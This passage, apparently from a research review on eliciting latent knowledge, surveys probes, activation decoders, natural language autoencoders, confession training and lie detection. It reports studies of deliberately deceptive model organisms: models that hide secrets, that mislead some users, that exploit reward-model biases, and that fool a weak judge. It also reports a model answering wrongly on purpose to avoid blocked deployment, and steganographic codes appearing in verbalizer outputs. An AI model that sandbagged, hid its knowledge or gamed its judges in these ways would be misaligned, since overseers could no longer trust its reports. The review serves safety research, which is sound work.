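The experiments also suggest that the consistency loss contributed little to the results. A much simpler method, which takes the direction along which the difference between the "yes" and "no" activations varies most across questions, made similar predictions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to fix the problem of prominent features. It groups similar pairs of texts and subtracts each group's average, which removes whatever distinguishes the groups. This helps if the groups correspond to "Banana" and "Shed", but it would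 remove the distinction between true and false if the groups happened to correspond to that instead.

### Models that give Bob wrong answers

To test whether a probe follows the truth or the model's output, researchers need a model that represents the truth internally but outputs something else. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by training eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of twelve datasets. The models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In addition problems with "Bob", for instance, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so for 35 + 42 it accepts 87 and rejects 77.

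The probes were trained only on Alice's prompts. On these prompts, "this is true" and "the model will say this is true" have the same labels, just as the direct translator and the human simulator agree on ARC's easy cases. Testing a probe on Bob's prompts reveals which of the two it has learned. In the hardest test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

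Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. On Bob's hard questions, a probe that had learned Bob's mistakes would score 0.53 on average, and one with full access to the truth would score 0.87. The best method closed 75% of this gap, which corresponds to about 0.79. It closed 89% when the questions didn't also get harder.

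The labels fit both the truth and the model's output, and training mostly produced probes that followed the truth. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem assumes that training has no such preference. The preference was strongest in the middle layers, and in later layers it was harder to predict which of the two a probe would follow. This gives some support to ARC's idea of penalizing a reporter for relying on late variables, although nothing in these experiments pushed the probes toward ARC's dishonest shortcut.

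The unsupervised probes did worse. CCS closed 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained, as intended, on everything, including Bob's prompts.

Reading out the truth took very little computation in these models. A linear probe trained with correct labels reached an AUROC of 0.862 on Bob's prompts and 0.867 on Alice's, so the model's knowledge was almost equally accessible whether or not it answered truthfully. This is unsurprising for addition, because the model has to work out the real sum to make Bob's mistake. But the result also held where the mistake doesn't require knowing the truth. In one dataset, Bob decides whether one sentence contradicts another just by looking for words such as "not" and "never", and the best probe still closed 86% of the gap.

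These models learned their facts in ordinary training and only later learned to mislead Bob, through a small adjustment to their weights. The adjustment may have left the old representation of the truth in place and changed only how the model used it. A predictor trained from the start to forecast what a camera shows would not have gone through these two stages.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) is closer to the SmartVault in this respect. Its models train on several measurements that stand in for an outcome, as the camera and the pressure plate stand in for the diamond. A detector learns only from cases where the measurements are right, and must then recognize the outcome in cases where they are wrong. Simple techniques beat the baselines but left considerable room for improvement. The remaining failures are hard to explain because, as Mallen and colleagues point out,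 nobody trained these models on the true outcome. The models may not have represented the outcome at all in the cases where a detector failed.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization, a method introduced in 2025, takes the idea of consistency further and doesn't need a probe. It searches for a set of true and false labels that don't contradict one another and that let the language model predict each label from the others. Developers then train the model on those labels. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this worked as well as training on the correct labels, which is surprising for a method that doesn't use them. The paper attributes the success to a preference for short descriptions, since labels that predict one another take fewer bits to write down.

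That explanation is only partly encouraging for ELK. A list of what people believe is also coherent, and in ARC's hard case, people's beliefs take fewer bits to describe than the truth, so we should expect the method to find those beliefs instead of the truth.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on data with this kind of competition. Instead of internal coherence maximization, they ran a stand-in that takes less compute, in which the model labels some examples, sees those labels in its next prompt, and labels again. They also tested CCS and an "easy-to-hard" probe trained on simple labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

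One dataset contained correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than two. Canavan and colleagues think that the methods track whichever feature is most salient to the model, and that agreement is more salient than punctuation.

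Another dataset consisted of public statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. Every method mostly predicted the political label when the question was about politics. All but one kind of method also predicted it more often than the factual label when the question was about accuracy. The easy-to-hard probe made this mistake too, despite having correct labels for the easy questions.

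Two further tests concern problems that the SmartVault would also have. One is that tampering is rare, so nearly all the examples would be harmless. Canavan and colleagues trained probes to detect malicious computer commands using training data that was 99% or 100% safe, and no method that used this data exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which was not trained on this data, reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. The larger model therefore had a good linear readout that the other methods failed to find.

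The last test mixed mathematics questions with political questions that have no correct answer. An ideal reporter would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics, but the reporters these methods produced were about equally confident about both. They didn't label the political questions ambiguous, although narrow elicitation allows that.

The researchers could see all these failures only because they had the right answers. Developers would use an unsupervised method when they don't have the right answers, so they might not notice a failure until it did serious damage.

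### Statements that take several steps to check

Mallen and colleagues made questions harder mainly by degree, for example by using larger numbers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) instead increases the number of steps needed to check a statement. Its easiest statements are like "The city of Paris is in France." Harder ones join two facts with "and", or involve counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A separate series uses equations with one, two or three operations.

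On Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes transferred well between easy statements, even across subjects. A probe trained on equations such as 37 + 15 = 52 had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts about cities. Probes transferred poorly once the model had to keep track of intermediate results. A probe trained on counting statements with two cities scored 0.57 on those with five, and one trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on those with three.

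The five-city statements show two separate losses. A probe trained on correct labels for exactly these statements scored 0.82, whereas probes for simple facts were nearly perfect. The difference between 0.82 and a perfect score is what a linear probe couldn't read even with the right labels. The difference between 0.57 and 0.82 comes from training on easier examples, which gave the probe a feature that worked for two cities and not for five. (With only two cities, the model can compare them directly and doesn't need to count.)

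The second loss is a small-scale example of how ARC's baseline strategy fails. The first might be an early sign that reading out what a model knows takes heavy computation, but Poulis and colleagues can't tell. They didn't compare the probes with the model's own answers, so they can't rule out that the model miscounted. They also read activations only at the last position in the text, and acknowledge that the model may encode truth in a way that no linear probe can detect. The harder statements were also longer, which could have affected the probes. The four models they tested had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

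Small changes in method had large effects on probes, even for simple facts. In some early layers, a probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" got almost every negated sentence backwards, classifying the true ones as false. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the direction that the probe learned, and for the simplest facts the new direction was almost unrelated to the old one. A probe's success on easy statements, in one layer and with one prompt, is therefore little reason on its own to trust it under other conditions.

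### Heeding any reporter that raises the alarm

Because none of these methods is reliable alone, ARC's rule of training many reporters and heeding any report of tampering becomes more attractive. Christiano and colleagues reason that a reporter that does well in training but fails on new cases has most likely learned something like human simulation. So when reporters disagree, the one that reports something a person wouldn't have noticed is more credible, even if no other reporter agrees with it.

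They would vary the data as well as the penalties. Some reporters would learn from a small, very carefully built dataset, and others from deliberately tricky cases that are more likely to contain errors. Some would learn from data that the predictor never saw, so that it couldn't predict with certainty what human evaluators can do. A risky choice for one reporter does little harm when there are many others. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that this would work in practice for ontology mismatch, but expect it to fail for models large enough to do their own optimization.

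The experiments offer some indirect evidence that using several reporters helps only if they fail for different reasons. When Alice's views were only implicit, almost half of the CCS probes learned them and the rest mostly didn't, so a collection of probes would have contained some honest ones. But the probes all tended to learn Alice's opinion when the prompt stated it outright, so adding more of the same kind would not have helped. Mallen and colleagues likewise note that a method no more accurate than existing sources is still useful if it makes different mistakes.

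Canavan and colleagues tested ensembles of 128 and 256 probes, which helped only partly. In the test with political statements, one version alone followed accuracy more than politics. These results don't test ARC's rule, because the ensembles added up the probes' scores, and a weighted sum of linear probes is itself a linear probe. If a single probe disagreed with the rest, the others would outweigh it, whereas under ARC's rule it would determine the result.

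False alarms could make ARC's rule expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 reporters, each of which detects a hidden theft with a probability of only 5% and wrongly rejects 1% of good plans. If their errors are independent, at least one reporter detects the theft with a probability of

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

but at least one also rejects a good plan with a probability of

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

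The second figure would fall to 1% only if each reporter wrongly rejected no more than about one good plan in 10,000. None of the probes described above comes close to that accuracy. A probe that had learned "Banana" would reject half of all plans, so developers would also have to exclude reporters that do badly on the questions people can check.

### Making the readout harder

A proper test of the hard case needs a model that uses a fact but stores it in a form that takes a lot of computation to read. A model that only withholds information is not enough. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained a model not to disclose software flaws that its overseer would miss. The model still withholds them under persistent prompting and some further training, but it writes them out in its private reasoning, where anyone with access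 could read them.

It would also help to know how a probe's accuracy grows with its size. Burns, Mallen and Poulis and their colleagues used linear probes, so their results give one point on that curve. If larger probes raised the score on the five-city statements from 0.82 to nearly 1, the model might have counted correctly and stored the result in a complicated form, or the probes might be finding the individual cities in the activations and doing the counting themselves.

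One could check this by training an equally large probe on activations from the model's first layer, before the model has done much computation. The comparison would measure how much more usable information a probe of that size can extract from the later activations than from the earlier ones. It is informative only for probes of moderate size, because a probe with no limits could recompute everything the model does.

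Large probes also make the original problem worse. Christiano and colleagues warn that if translating a concept takes more computation than the predictor itself, a reporter can easily invent the structure its evaluators hope to find. High accuracy on questions that people can answer would then be poor evidence of honesty, so researchers would need to test the probe on questions where the truth differs from the expected answer. Quirky models provide such questions. If Bob's mistakes concerned statements that take many steps to check, researchers could see whether larger probes trained on Alice's easy questions still recover the truth or begin to repeat what the model tells Bob.

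## Experiments with models that describe activations or are trained to be honest

ARC's reporter was supposed to answer any question in ordinary language, whereas a linear probe answers one question with one number. The closest counterpart to the reporter today is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. This decoder is usually a copy of the model it reads, with a small set of added weights that researchers train. It is far larger than a linear probe, so it might be able to perform a translation that takes much more computation. But it has also learned what people usually believe, which a human simulator needs.

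### How a decoder takes in activations

In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations, and a way to train a model to do it. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), each training example starts from a "control prompt" that gives the target model some property, such as a persona. A commercial language model writes this prompt, a question about the property, and the answer. Researchers record the target's activations as it processes the prompt.

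Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider mixture of questions. Suppose the target has read a film review. Their method works as follows:

1. Record the target's activations at one layer. This gives one vector (a list of numbers) for each token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. Write a prompt for the decoder that contains the layer's number, one placeholder per vector, and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?"
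3. Run the decoder, and after its second layer add each vector to the decoder's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the remaining layers process the result and produce an answer. In training, adjust the added weights to make the correct answer more likely.

The formula for the third step is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where h is the decoder's activation, v is the recorded vector, and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. The rescaling gives v the same length as h, so the decoder can accept vectors from different layers. The decoder never receives the review itself.

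The training set had about a million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Example | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "What is the assistant's tone?" | The control prompt |
| Classification | "Is this statement true?" | Seven existing labeled datasets |
| Context prediction | Give up to 20 tokens that came before or after | The text itself |

Training took 10 hours on one graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours for one with 70 billion. This easily meets ARC's competitiveness requirement for training, but answering each question then requires running a model as large as the target.

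The labels do less to favor honesty. The instruction-task labels resemble those a vault operator could give after planning a trick, because the control prompt determines the answer even if the conversation doesn't reveal it. But a careful reader could often guess the answer from the conversation. The classification labels, like those in ARC's baseline strategy, fit an honest reporter and a human simulator equally well. Context prediction may even favor the human simulator, since it trains the decoder to recover the text, and a human simulator begins by recovering the observations.

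### Reading the text instead of the model

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether decoders read anything from a model's activations beyond the input text. They first used an existing benchmark that asks for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. A LatentQA decoder for Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% of the questions correctly, and the same language model also scored 64% when given the original text and no activations. The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama, which also scored about 64%. Success on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a decoder reads anything except the text.

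They then built a test in which the text isn't enough. They invented people with six attributes each, such as a country of origin and a favorite food, and trained the target on their biographies, which the decoder had never seen. The target's prompt contained only a person's name. The table gives the results for country of origin.

| Attributes in the biographies | Model with text only | Decoder with activations |
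|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | 36% | 72% |
| Shuffled between people | 2% | 3% |
| Entirely made up | 0% | 0% |

A good guess from the name is often right in the first row but usually wrong in the second, where the decoder failed. When it read activations from a target trained on the shuffled biographies, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. The decoder behaved like a human simulator, recovering the name and giving the answer that someone who knew only the name would guess.

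In the reverse test, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a decoder on invented people and applied it to a target model that had not been trained on them. The target had no information about these people, but the decoder still gave the correct answer in 12–45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but all of them came from the decoder rather than the target.

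Karvonen and colleagues took up this objection and ran their own version of the shuffled test. On open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained decoder to about 14% with the full training mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. So these decoders extract something that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues also argue that nobody knows the highest achievable score. The target models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people, but did little better than chance when the same questions were asked in yes-or-no form. A fact that a model can recall when asked may be missing from its latent state while it reads a name.

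### Secrets that a model uses but won't reveal

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information and deny having it. They hid three kinds of secret:

- A word, such as "gold", which the model hints at in a guessing game but never says.
- An instruction in the prompt, written in the encoding Base64, which the model follows without disclosing it.
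- The user's gender, which affects the model's advice.

A smaller language model, the auditor, had to guess the secret. It got one guess for the word or the gender and five for the instruction. The researchers compared methods that only feed text to the model with methods that use its internal state. One internal method, the logit lens, converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Another, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations into a small number of recognizable features.

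The most effective methods prefilled the start of the model's reply, for instance with "My secret is:", or had the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Neither used the model's internal state. With these methods the auditor found the instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time. Methods that used the internal state helped less but fairly consistently. No method worked well for the secret word when the auditor's prompts asked for it directly, although asking for the word in another language made prefilled replies more effective.

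Cywiński and colleagues say the internal methods did worse because a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving its secret. The secret then plays no part in what the model does on that input, so there may be nothing to elicit if knowing something means using it, as Christiano suggests. The internal methods looked much better in the paper's first draft, where the word and gender models had been trained on little besides their secrets. That training left unusually obvious traces in the activations, and adding unrelated conversations to the training data removed the advantage.

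Karvonen and colleagues' decoders did better than the earlier internal methods on all three secrets. They named the secret word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method, and identified the hidden instruction in 59%, compared with 52%. They matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three.

These experiments show that the decoder doesn't work only from the visible text, at least for the secret word, which never appears there. But they are an easy test of ELK. The secrets are a common word, a short instruction and a gender, so there is no ontology mismatch, and if a model reveals its secret after three words of prompting, it has already translated that secret into human terms.

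### Rewarding descriptions for being useful

Some newer decoders need few labels or none. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, put a bottleneck between the target model and the decoder. An encoder reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at one layer, scores 32,768 learned concepts, and passes on only the 16 strongest for each token. The encoder doesn't receive the question put to the decoder, so it has to select concepts that are useful in general.

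In the first stage of training, the target reads 32 tokens of web text, the encoder compresses the activations for the last 16 of them, and the decoder learns to predict the 16 tokens that follow. In the second stage, the decoder learns to answer questions about what the target assumes about a user. The answers come from the target's replies, and the dataset includes only conversations in which several replies agree.

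The bottleneck makes answers easier to check because an auditor can look up the concepts behind each one. For example, when the target refused a harmful request, it typically cited the user's safety. The decoder cited legal liability, and concepts related to liability were active. Other cases are less convincing, such as when Huang and colleagues list the names "Jeff" and "Luis" among the concepts relevant to a user being male.

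The bottleneck doesn't prevent the decoder from recovering the text. A choice of 16 concepts out of 32,768 can carry about 196 bits per token, and identifying the token takes only about 17. The labels in the second stage also depend on the target's answers to questions. A decoder that learned to predict those answers would fit the labels perfectly, even where the answers were false.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders do without questions altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target together. The verbalizer turns one activation vector into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor turns the paragraphs back into a vector. Both improve as the reconstruction gets closer to the original. The measure of success is

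fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

which is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. The autoencoders reached 0.6–0.8.

The reconstructor corresponds to the helper in ARC's contest. Steganography, ARC's counterexample, appeared in some early runs, where the verbalizer's text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction improved. To avoid this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbalizer to imitate summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They then checked the finished autoencoders by shuffling the paragraphs, paraphrasing them, or translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the wording contained little hidden information. They still think that enough further training would probably produce a hidden code.

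These checks can't detect the subtler code that ARC described, in which the reporter picks whichever story is most useful to the helper. A paraphrase of a false story is still the same false story. Another of their experiments suggests that something like this happens. They deleted individual claims from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did the most damage, but deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. For a passage about Korean history, for instance, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. A claim like this is wrong, but it can still point the reconstructor toward the right region, so the reward gives the verbalizer a reason to keep it. (The differences were noisy for individual passages.)

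Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method, found that a decoder's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites these results as early evidence that a description can identify an activation without describing it well.

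The imitation stage is a separate problem because Claude Opus 4.5 is instructed to work out what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. The verbalizer therefore starts out giving an outside observer's plausible guess, and only the later reward ties its descriptions to the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this stage introduces unknown biases, which they try to limit by using mostly ordinary text instead of conversations.

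### Measuring what decoders make up

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often the descriptions contained invented details by having another model extract checkable claims and compare them with the text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed about the same throughout training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and confirm anything important by other methods.

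This worked well in one case, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model switched languages, which made the researchers suspect faulty training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

However, the error rates cover only claims about the text. ELK is concerned with claims about what the model believes, which can't be checked against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to get around this by studying one belief, that the conversation is a test. They sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the response as "aware" if the description of the activations at any of those tokens mentioned being tested. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations,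 and on 7 of those 10 the model never said it suspected a test. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

The measure also fell or stayed level when the researchers rewrote the test questions to look more realistic. But a human simulator would produce all of these results, because an observer who read the conversations would also find the tests more suspicious than ordinary use. A third experiment is harder to explain this way, because the researchers left the prompts unchanged and added a vector to the model's activations that pushed it toward or away from the idea of a test. The descriptions changed accordingly. But the researchers had made the vector from a prompt stating that the model was being tested, so the verbalizer may have detected traces of such a statement rather than a belief that the model was being tested.

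Asking the model afterwards whether it was being tested would take less work, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that the model could then draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, or lie. The verbalizer sees only one activation, so it has less to reason from, and it is rewarded for describing that activation. They present this as speculation and concede that the verbalizer could in principle infer things the activation doesn't contain.

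*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has a better control for guesses from the text. One task is to identify an essay writer's native language, out of nine, from an essay in English. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B either the essay or an autoencoder's descriptions of four to eight of Qwen's own activations from random places in the essay. Qwen was more accurate with only the descriptions than with the essay for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried. Reconstructing the essay from the descriptions and asking Qwen about it wouldn't produce this result. However, the native language is still something people can label, and the experiment doesn't show whether Qwen had already worked it out or the verbalizer inferred it from other clues.

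Decoders that answer questions have an additional weakness, because the question influences what they make up. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into question-answering decoders, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by up to ten percentage points. A reliable measure of confidence would help. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five such measures on the secret-word task, using decoders with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Asking the decoder to write down its confidence was useless. If the auditor can list the possible answers in advance, having the decoder score each one gives the best accuracy and the clearest separation of right from wrong answers. Otherwise, the best-calibrated measure is how often twenty sampled answers agree. But agreement can't expose a human simulator, which would give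 the same wrong answer every time.

Developers can also train decoders to invent less. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) distinguishes descriptions that are too vague ("an award ceremony was held") from fluent descriptions that give the wrong date or host, and adds a training stage in which the decoder learns from comparisons between better and worse descriptions. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which fine-tuned decoders don't report particular concepts. It distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the decoder can put it into words.

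### Whether more computation reads out more

If translation takes heavy computation, larger decoders should recover facts that smaller ones miss. There is little evidence that they do. Huang and colleagues varied the number of concepts that pass through the bottleneck and the number of trainable weights in the decoder, and neither made a significant difference. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 did better than those for two smaller Claude models on four of five tests, but the targets and the amount of training also differed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* found that the decoder's capacity affects how well it recovers the source text, which a text-only reporter also needs to do.

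A decoder's match to its target model seems to matter more than its general ability. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that a model trained to explain itself generally does better than a different model trained to explain it, even a much more capable one. In Li and Ceballos Arroyo's experiments, a decoder trained on Llama's activations named the right currency in 79% of cases when it was built from Llama and 0% when it was built from Ministral.

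Karvonen and colleagues improved most scores by replacing many of the labeled questions with context prediction while keeping the number of training examples at 400,000. Increasing the number to a million improved scores further. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends giving the decoder activations from several layers and positions, and says the largest gains will probably come from a better unsupervised training task. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), the decoder receives activations from every layer and predicts whether the assistant responded truthfully.

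Adding steps would increase an already large amount of computation. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation takes about five million tokens. Longer reasoning would also give the decoder more opportunity to work out an answer that the target never had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a verbalizer that sees so little because it has less opportunity to do this. None of these comparisons increases only the decoder's computation while testing for the same fact, one that the target has been shown to use, so they don't show whether a failed readout in the hard case would need a larger decoder or a different one.

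Anthropic's auditing test has a related difficulty. The researchers had trained a model to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers, partly by training it on documents about a made-up Oxford study of those biases. Auditing agents with an autoencoder could discover this without access to the training data, and the autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. But the verbalizer was a copy of the dishonest model and had been trained on the same documents, so the study's name may have come from that training instead of from the activations. Researchers could check this by building the verbalizer from a copy made before the model was trained on the documents. This looks feasible, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders still reconstruct a model's activations nearly as well after the model is lightly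 trained further.

### Training a model to report on itself

Instead of training a separate reporter, developers can train the model to report honestly on itself. Li and Guo take a step in this direction, using labels from existing interpretability methods. Some of their questions are about how the output would change if someone replaced part of the model's activations. The answers are hard to guess from the text alone, so these labels favor honest readout more than any of those above. However, they cover only facts that researchers can already establish by experiment, which excludes the location of a hidden diamond.

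OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a more direct method. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, it is asked to write a confession that lists every instruction it should have followed and whether it did. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep that reward and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

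In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI defines this rate as a share of all answers, so if the model misbehaved in 20% of them, it would have hidden more than a fifth of its misbehavior.

The scoring model doesn't need to know what really happened. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty pays anyway if

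P(judge accepts an honest confession) > P(judge accepts a false denial)

and that this usually holds, because someone who cheated can point to the evidence. In one experiment they used a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The task was to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words in turn, and the model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet these became more honest, until the model admitted nearly every violation.

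The inequality could easily fail to hold in the SmartVault. Even a poor judge can count the words in a sentence that a confession points to. But the judge may have no way to confirm a confession that a series of harmless-looking actions corrupted the camera through an unknown property of transistors. If, to use invented numbers, the judge accepted this confession 30% of the time and accepted "the camera is working" 99% of the time, training would reward the denial.

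It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to honesty. OpenAI's researchers looked for deliberate omissions in the confessions the model gave before this training and found none, so there may have been little lying to correct. In their follow-up, the training mainly made the model less likely to say it was unsure whether it had misbehaved and more likely to admit outright that it had failed. The result apparently got worse in one test, where the model had reason to believe that a high score would prevent its deployment and answered questions wrongly on purpose. It often admitted to the wrong answers without giving its reason for them, which an observer couldn't see.

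Barak and colleagues point out that a model writing a confession can draw on the activations from its original answer, including any reasoning it never wrote down. They want to know whether this makes confessions more accurate about a model's own answers than about another model's. This would be a good test of the two reporters, since a simulator that works from the visible conversation should do equally well on both. They also concede that a model might confess honestly to what its developers ask about but not to what they never thought to ask.

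### Honesty on questions that people can't check

In November 2025, Anthropic compared methods for making models honest and for detecting lies on 32 deliberately dishonest models, according to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier*. Simple methods did best. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that further training on general examples of honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%. Asking a model separately whether its own statement was a lie detected lies with an AUROC of 0.82–0.88.

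Training on honest self-reports alone raised the share to 52%, including in models trained to lie about unrelated subjects. ARC's baseline needs this kind of transfer. But it seems to occur only if the model would otherwise have lied in the training examples, since training on questions it already answers honestly corrects nothing. The researchers also tried to create a section of the output in which the model would always be honest, but this worked no better than making the model more honest in general, and the section contained the same lies as the ordinary answers.

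Results like these are hard to interpret if the models don't believe the opposite of what they say. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence automatically. Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* that existing test models often fail this requirement. Their summary of the work covers seven families of such models and, for most of them, finds only limited evidence that the model holds the belief it supposedly conceals. They built 13 replacement models that reason in writing before they answer, and checked that reasoning for the hidden belief. This makes the test sounder but also easier than ELK, because a model that writes its belief down has already translated it into human language.

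Lie detectors trained on one kind of lie also transfer poorly to others. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, detectors tested on kinds of lies they weren't trained on barely outperformed a language model that was simply told to look for lies, and larger models given such instructions often outperformed the detectors.

Honesty may not be a single trait that training can instill. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* trained mid-sized models on the models' own plausible but false reasoning, which usually had almost the same later effects as training on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what a model knew made it only slightly more dishonest about other things. These results make accidental dishonesty less worrying, but if lies on one subject barely spread to others, honesty learned on questions that people can check may not spread reliably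 to questions they can't.
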